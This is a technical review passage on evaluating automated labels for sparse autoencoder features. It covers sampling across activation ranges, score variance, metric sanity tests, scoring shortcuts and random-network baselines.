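### When a wider sample makes the label worse

The labeller produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when it saw only the strongest examples of one autoencoder feature. When it saw examples from across the activation range, it added cushions and zones, along with "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

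If the test used the usual 200 passages, an accuracy of 0.74 means 52 errors. If these were all missed firings, the narrow label fit only 48 of the 100 firing passages. The wider label is clearly better here, though it reads like a list of unrelated things. The feature may respond to words that contain "buff", and then a shorter label would work as well.

The second feature showed the opposite result. The labeller described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, when it saw the feature's strongest examples. It described words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity when it saw examples from across the range. The food label had a detection accuracy of 0.89, while the other label had 0.54, barely better than guessing.

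In this case, the food concept was present across most of the feature's activation range, but the labeller missed it in the less obvious examples. An accuracy of 0.89 means 22 errors in 200 passages. Even if every error was a firing passage that the food label missed, the label still fit 78 of the 100 firing passages, which came equally from every strength.

A label written from the strongest examples may still describe the weak ones correctly, and showing the labeller more of the range doesn't guarantee a better label. It would be sensible to write one label from the strongest examples and another from examples across the range, test both on the whole range, and keep the better one. The chosen label would then need to be scored again on new examples, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

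Telling the labeller how strong each activation is seems to help very little. When Paulo and colleagues removed this information from the prompt, the median fuzzing and detection scores each fell by 0.01. A prompt that asked for separate descriptions of the strong and weak examples might help more.

### How much scores vary from sample to sample

Two runs can pick different examples even when they follow the same rule for choosing them. In July 2026 van der Ben and colleagues measured how this and other choices affect the score by changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the labelling model, the wording of the label, or the design of the autoencoder. The table shows how much of the variation in score they attribute to each part for Pythia-160M, a small language model. "Purity" measures whether the passages that fit the label are also the ones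 with the highest activations.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Labelling model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Researchers often use these scores to decide which autoencoder design is better, yet the design accounts for almost none of the variation in them. In the larger Apertus-8B model, the design accounted for up to 15% of the variation in detection scores and at most 3% in the other scores. The effect of the corpus is partly legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but there is no similar justification for the effect of which examples are drawn.

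The problem can lie in the scorer's sample rather than the labeller's. For one feature, five draws of examples led to nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Comparing the wording of the labels would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

Each of the five draws took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. The mean simulation score for these draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 and averaged 0.19. It was 0.71 on the same corpus in a separate part of the study that used the ten strongest passages. Detection scores differed much less, at about 0.62 for the random draws and 0.66 for the strongest passages. Simulation scores may therefore depend heavily on using the very strongest examples, although the two parts of the study didn't use exactly the same features.

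The differences between draws are larger than expected. The means cover about 240 features, so chance in choosing passages for each feature separately should move them by only about 0.02. Something must have affected many features at once. The program may have picked the same positions in the ranking for every feature, giving some draws stronger examples than others. If so, part of what the study counts as random variation is an effect of activation strength. Publishing the rank of each sampled passage would show whether this happened.

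The study can't show how scores behave at the weak end, because all the draws for common features come from near the top of the activation range. For rare features, the draws can include the weakest activating passages. Of the 258 Pythia features with at least one activating passage in the main corpus, 115 had fewer than ten, so their "ten strongest" passages were all the activating passages they had.

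How strong a firing must be to count as a top example depends on the size of the dataset. If a unit's firing strengths are exponentially distributed, the ten strongest out of 100 firings begin at about half the maximum. Out of 10,000 firings they begin at 75%, and out of a million at 83%. A larger dataset represents the unit's overall behaviour better, but it also moves the top ten further from a typical firing.

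Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper report its corpus, its labelling model, how many examples it used and how it selected them, the number of draws, and at least one measure of stability. This would help, particularly if authors described the labeller's sample and the scorer's sample separately.

### What current pipelines and public labels use

Sampling from the top remains common in 2026, as the papers in the first section show. Van der Ben and colleagues call the ten strongest passages the standard choice for labelling and also use the ten strongest as the firing passages in their detection test. They describe the test passages as held out, but it isn't clear how both sets can be the top ten without overlapping.

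Public collections can mix labels from different methods. Paulo and colleagues released their labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders with Neuronpedia, and they describe a labelling method that samples excerpts from different activation quantiles. Other labels on Neuronpedia seem to follow the 2023 method, which uses only the strongest excerpts. So two labels on the site can look alike but be based on excerpts from very different parts of the activation range.

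Anyone relying on a label should find out which examples the labeller saw. If there is no record, they can check the label against 20 randomly chosen firings in a few minutes. If the label fits only half of the feature's firings, there is about a 94% chance that at least seven of the 20 won't fit it.

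## Which scores expose a label that fits only strong activations

After a scorer judges the examples, a formula, or metric, turns those judgements into a score. Some metrics hide a poor fit even when the examples cover every activation strength. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, which together cover the methods of 19 earlier studies.

### The pet neuron

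The paper's simplest example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

For a neuron that fires on all images of pets and no others, the labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect specificity, which the paper calls recall, because every image that makes the neuron fire shows an animal. "Pet" and "dog" both get perfect sensitivity, the paper's precision, because the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets a perfect overlap, which is the number of images where the neuron fires and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

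Raters who see only the top-activating images are measuring specificity. This method treats activations above a cut-off as on and the rest as off, then counts how many of the "on" images fit the label. The score doesn't depend on whether the label also fits "off" images, so a label that is too broad is not penalized.

A label's scores also don't drop when it misses firings below the cut-off. Suppose the pet neuron fires strongly on the dogs and weakly on the cat, with the cut-off between the two. The label "dog" then has a specificity of 100%, although it is wrong for a third of the firings. Its overlap is also 100%, because the cat counts as off.

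### Halving and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues made a test for each of the two kinds of mistake. Both tests start with a good label and the list of inputs it fits. The missing-labels test drops each input with probability one half, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which simulates a label that is too broad.

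A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score. The team required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to show this drop for over 90% of units in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched their labels perfectly.

| Result | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines specificity and sensitivity), area under the precision-recall curve |
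| Fail the missing-labels test | Sensitivity, difference in mean activation |
| Fail the extra-labels test | Specificity, balanced accuracy, top-and-random correlation |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |

Most failures occur on units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of a million inputs and its label fits exactly those. The extra-labels test adds about 1,000 wrong inputs to the label, which lowers overlap from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on silent ones. It falls only to 0.9995, because the label is still correct for nearly all of the 999,000 silent inputs.

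Correlation passes on a random sample of inputs but fails on a sample that mixes top-activating and random inputs. The team's mixed sample had 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. For the unit above, the random half has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any of the wrong inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with high simulation scores did so badly when Huang and colleagues tested them.

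The result for rank correlation is harder to apply to Anthropic's 2023 scoring, although the paper groups the two together, because Anthropic's wider sample would catch some labels that are too broad.

In a second check, the team used neurons with known roles, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how reliably each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, overlap 0.81, specificity 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. This is good evidence about which metrics distinguish correct labels, but weaker evidence about weak activations, because training pushes each final-layer neuron towards a single class.

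### When the missing labels are all at the weak end

The missing-labels test removes labels at random, but a label based on top examples is most likely to miss weak activations. The table gives the calculated effect of missing them on each metric, for a rare unit with exponentially distributed activation strengths. It assumes that the label either fits an input or doesn't, that it never fits an input on which the unit is silent, and that every activation above zero counts as on.

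| Firings the label fits | Specificity on the top 20 | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A random half | about 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The strongest half | 100% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The strongest tenth | 100% | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Correlation falls when the missing labels are random, so it passes the published test. But it rises when the missing labels are all on weak firings, and a label that fits only the strongest tenth of firings scores higher than one that fits all of them. A yes-or-no label predicts the same value for weak and strong firings, which lowers its correlation with the actual activations. A label that leaves out the weak firings avoids this.

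A simulator that predicts each activation's strength can avoid this problem, since a perfect prediction has a correlation of 1. With yes-or-no judgements, overlap and F1 expose the misfit only if weak firings count as on. Reporting specificity separately for each tenth of the firings is simpler and also shows where the label stops fitting.

### Restoring natural frequencies

A scorer that samples every activation interval sees far more firings than ordinary text contains. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each example a weight that reflects how common it really is. Anthropic's 2023 team tried it on their automated scoring test. Tokens from random text got a weight of 1, and tokens from an activation interval got a weight of

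share of all tokens on which the feature fires × share of those firings that fall in the interval

If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, which is frequent for this autoencoder, the test's 90 tokens of random text have a total weight of 90, while the tokens from all the intervals have a total weight of about 0.02. The score then depends almost entirely on the random text, in which we would expect the feature to fire 0.09 times.

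Predicting zero almost everywhere is therefore a good strategy. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. A label that fits only the strongest tenth of those firings is wrong on 0.09% of tokens. A label that fits every firing but also 1% of silent tokens makes about 11 times as many errors. The team found that the weighting favoured labels that were too restrictive and heavily penalised even a low rate of false positives. Many features' scores dropped to nearly zero, while neurons, which fire more often, were less affected.

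The weights correctly describe ordinary text, where someone using the second label to find firings would get ten false alarms for each real one. But a single weighted score combines two separate problems, so a label's false alarms can hide its missed firings. It would be more informative to use the natural frequencies only to average over examples with firings, and to separately report the false-alarm rate on text without firings.

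### Asking people about the whole range

Rare concepts cause a similar problem when people rate labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and online workers' judgements of whether its label fits each image. Having workers judge all 50,000 images in the dataset would have cost about $600 per label, but a small random sample might contain no images of the concept.

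The team therefore used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to guess which images contained the concept. They measured how far each image's activation and SigLIP's estimate were from their averages, and chose images in proportion to the product of the two. They spread a fifth of the selection probability evenly over all images so that none was excluded. To correct for the uneven selection, they gave an image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample a fiftieth of the weight. This method needed roughly a fifteenth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

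As in the curve study, false positives can outnumber the real examples of a rare concept. Workers in a trial gave the wrong answer 23% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appeared in 50 of the 50,000 images, workers would correctly identify about 39 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others as containing it.

The team used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the concept was to be present given the workers' answers. With a starting probability of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. The preferred version replaces the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

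The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Five methods each labelled every neuron with one concept or description, and three workers judged each of 180 images per label, which cost $2,160 in total. In an earlier version, released in 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used 90 images and two workers and found the same winner.

Linear Explanations, the weighted-sum method, won even though it was limited here to one concept. Its average correlation was 0.21, and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 0.15. The team thinks it won because it was the only method fitted to the entire activation range. The team also suggests that two newer methods based on language models did worse partly because they focused on strong activations and produced labels that were too specific.

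This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, and SigLIP contributed to the final ratings. When the team combined the workers' answers without SigLIP's estimates, the averages were 0.11 and 0.10, and the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network. A cleaner comparison would fit the same method once to the whole range and once to only the top images. Even the best labels, with a correlation of 0.21, accounted for about 4% of the variation in activation.

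### High scores without the label

A scorer might also get a high score without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this with simple rules that use only the layout of the test excerpts. The main dataset was 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens.

Either of two clues is enough to guess most of the answers. Neuronpedia had cut each firing excerpt so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token, and the wrongly marked excerpts had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

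| How the scorer decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the label and the excerpt | 0.84 |
| "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.98 |
| "Yes" or "no" based on the number of marks | 0.97 |

Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. The middle-token result depends partly on that reconstruction. If the wrong marks were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.88 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The number of marks is more certain because it follows from the stored activations.

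In simulation scoring, a simulator can similarly do well on a top-and-random sample by separating strong excerpts from random ones, without knowing which tokens the neuron responds to. OpenAI's 2023 neuron data lists the five excerpts with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts firing throughout those five excerpts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule.

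There is little evidence that language models exploit these clues. In the 16 cases per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also used another model to simulate 49 features, both on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on text cut at random positions. The average score was higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts, but the two rankings of the features were similar (correlation 0.73).

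Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, giving right and wrong excerpts the same pattern of marks, and reporting the best score a rule can get without the label. Swapping labels between features is another useful control. On the randomly cut text, the model scored 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with swapped ones. Repeating this control for each tenth of a feature's firings would show how far down the activation range the label still helps.

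### Ranking a strong, a medium and a weak example

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) designed a test for a feature's second meanings, which ordinary scores miss. Their hypothetical feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a scorer given the label "Socrates" can get a perfect score by predicting that the feature never fires.

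The DAME test divides a feature's activations into low, medium and high groups. For each question, a language model sees one example from each group, without the activations, and has to order them by activation using only the label. The score is the share of questions where the model gets the exact order right, and random guessing would average one in six.

To check DAME, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct label and a wrong one. The wrong label swapped the strong and medium activations but did not change which inputs made the feature fire. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A test based on predicting approximate activation values did so for 67, and tests based only on predicting whether the feature fired, such as detection and fuzzing, did so for at most 22. Detection and fuzzing are therefore poor ways to check whether a label is right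 about activation strength.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. They expected the features that supply the largest share of total activation to be the most important to get right. These features scored slightly worse than the rest (61.8% compared with 64.1%). The gap was about five or six points for two autoencoder designs that keep a fixed number of features active, but Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant one.

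A label that always identifies the strongest of the three examples, but only that one, will score 50%, because the model will guess the order of the other two correctly half the time. A score of 62% could therefore mean that the model was able to use the label to order the two weaker examples in only about a quarter of the questions.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a feature has a second meaning. If a feature fired only on Arabic script, but its strength varied for reasons unrelated to the script, the label "Arabic script" wouldn't help rank the three examples. The score would be about 17% even though the label fit every firing. DAME is most useful alongside a measure of specificity in each group, which would distinguish this case from one where the label is wrong about the weak examples.

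### A perfect fit in a network that has learned nothing

The single-token features from Anthropic's shuffled model are a problem for every metric above, not just simulation scores. If a feature fires only on "span" or "file", a label that names the token could get perfect specificity, sensitivity and overlap.

In the shuffled network, features not tied to one token scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Such features from the real network scored better.

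Testing the features' effects on the model's output separated the two networks more clearly. A language model used each label to predict whether various tokens were likely to follow when the feature fired. Its median accuracy was 74% for the real network's features and about 50%, no better than chance, for the shuffled network's. Human raters also scored the real network higher, partly because the rubric gave points for effects on the output.

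Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the problem persists in larger models. They compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the two versions overlapped, and both were far above those of a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

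Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if features there respond to more abstract concepts, but stayed low in randomised models. Because this measure uses only the top examples, it can't show whether a feature keeps responding to the same token when it fires weakly. Calculating the spread separately for each tenth of the firings, ranked by strength, would show that and help to separate single-token features from those whose label names a broader concept and fits throughout the range.
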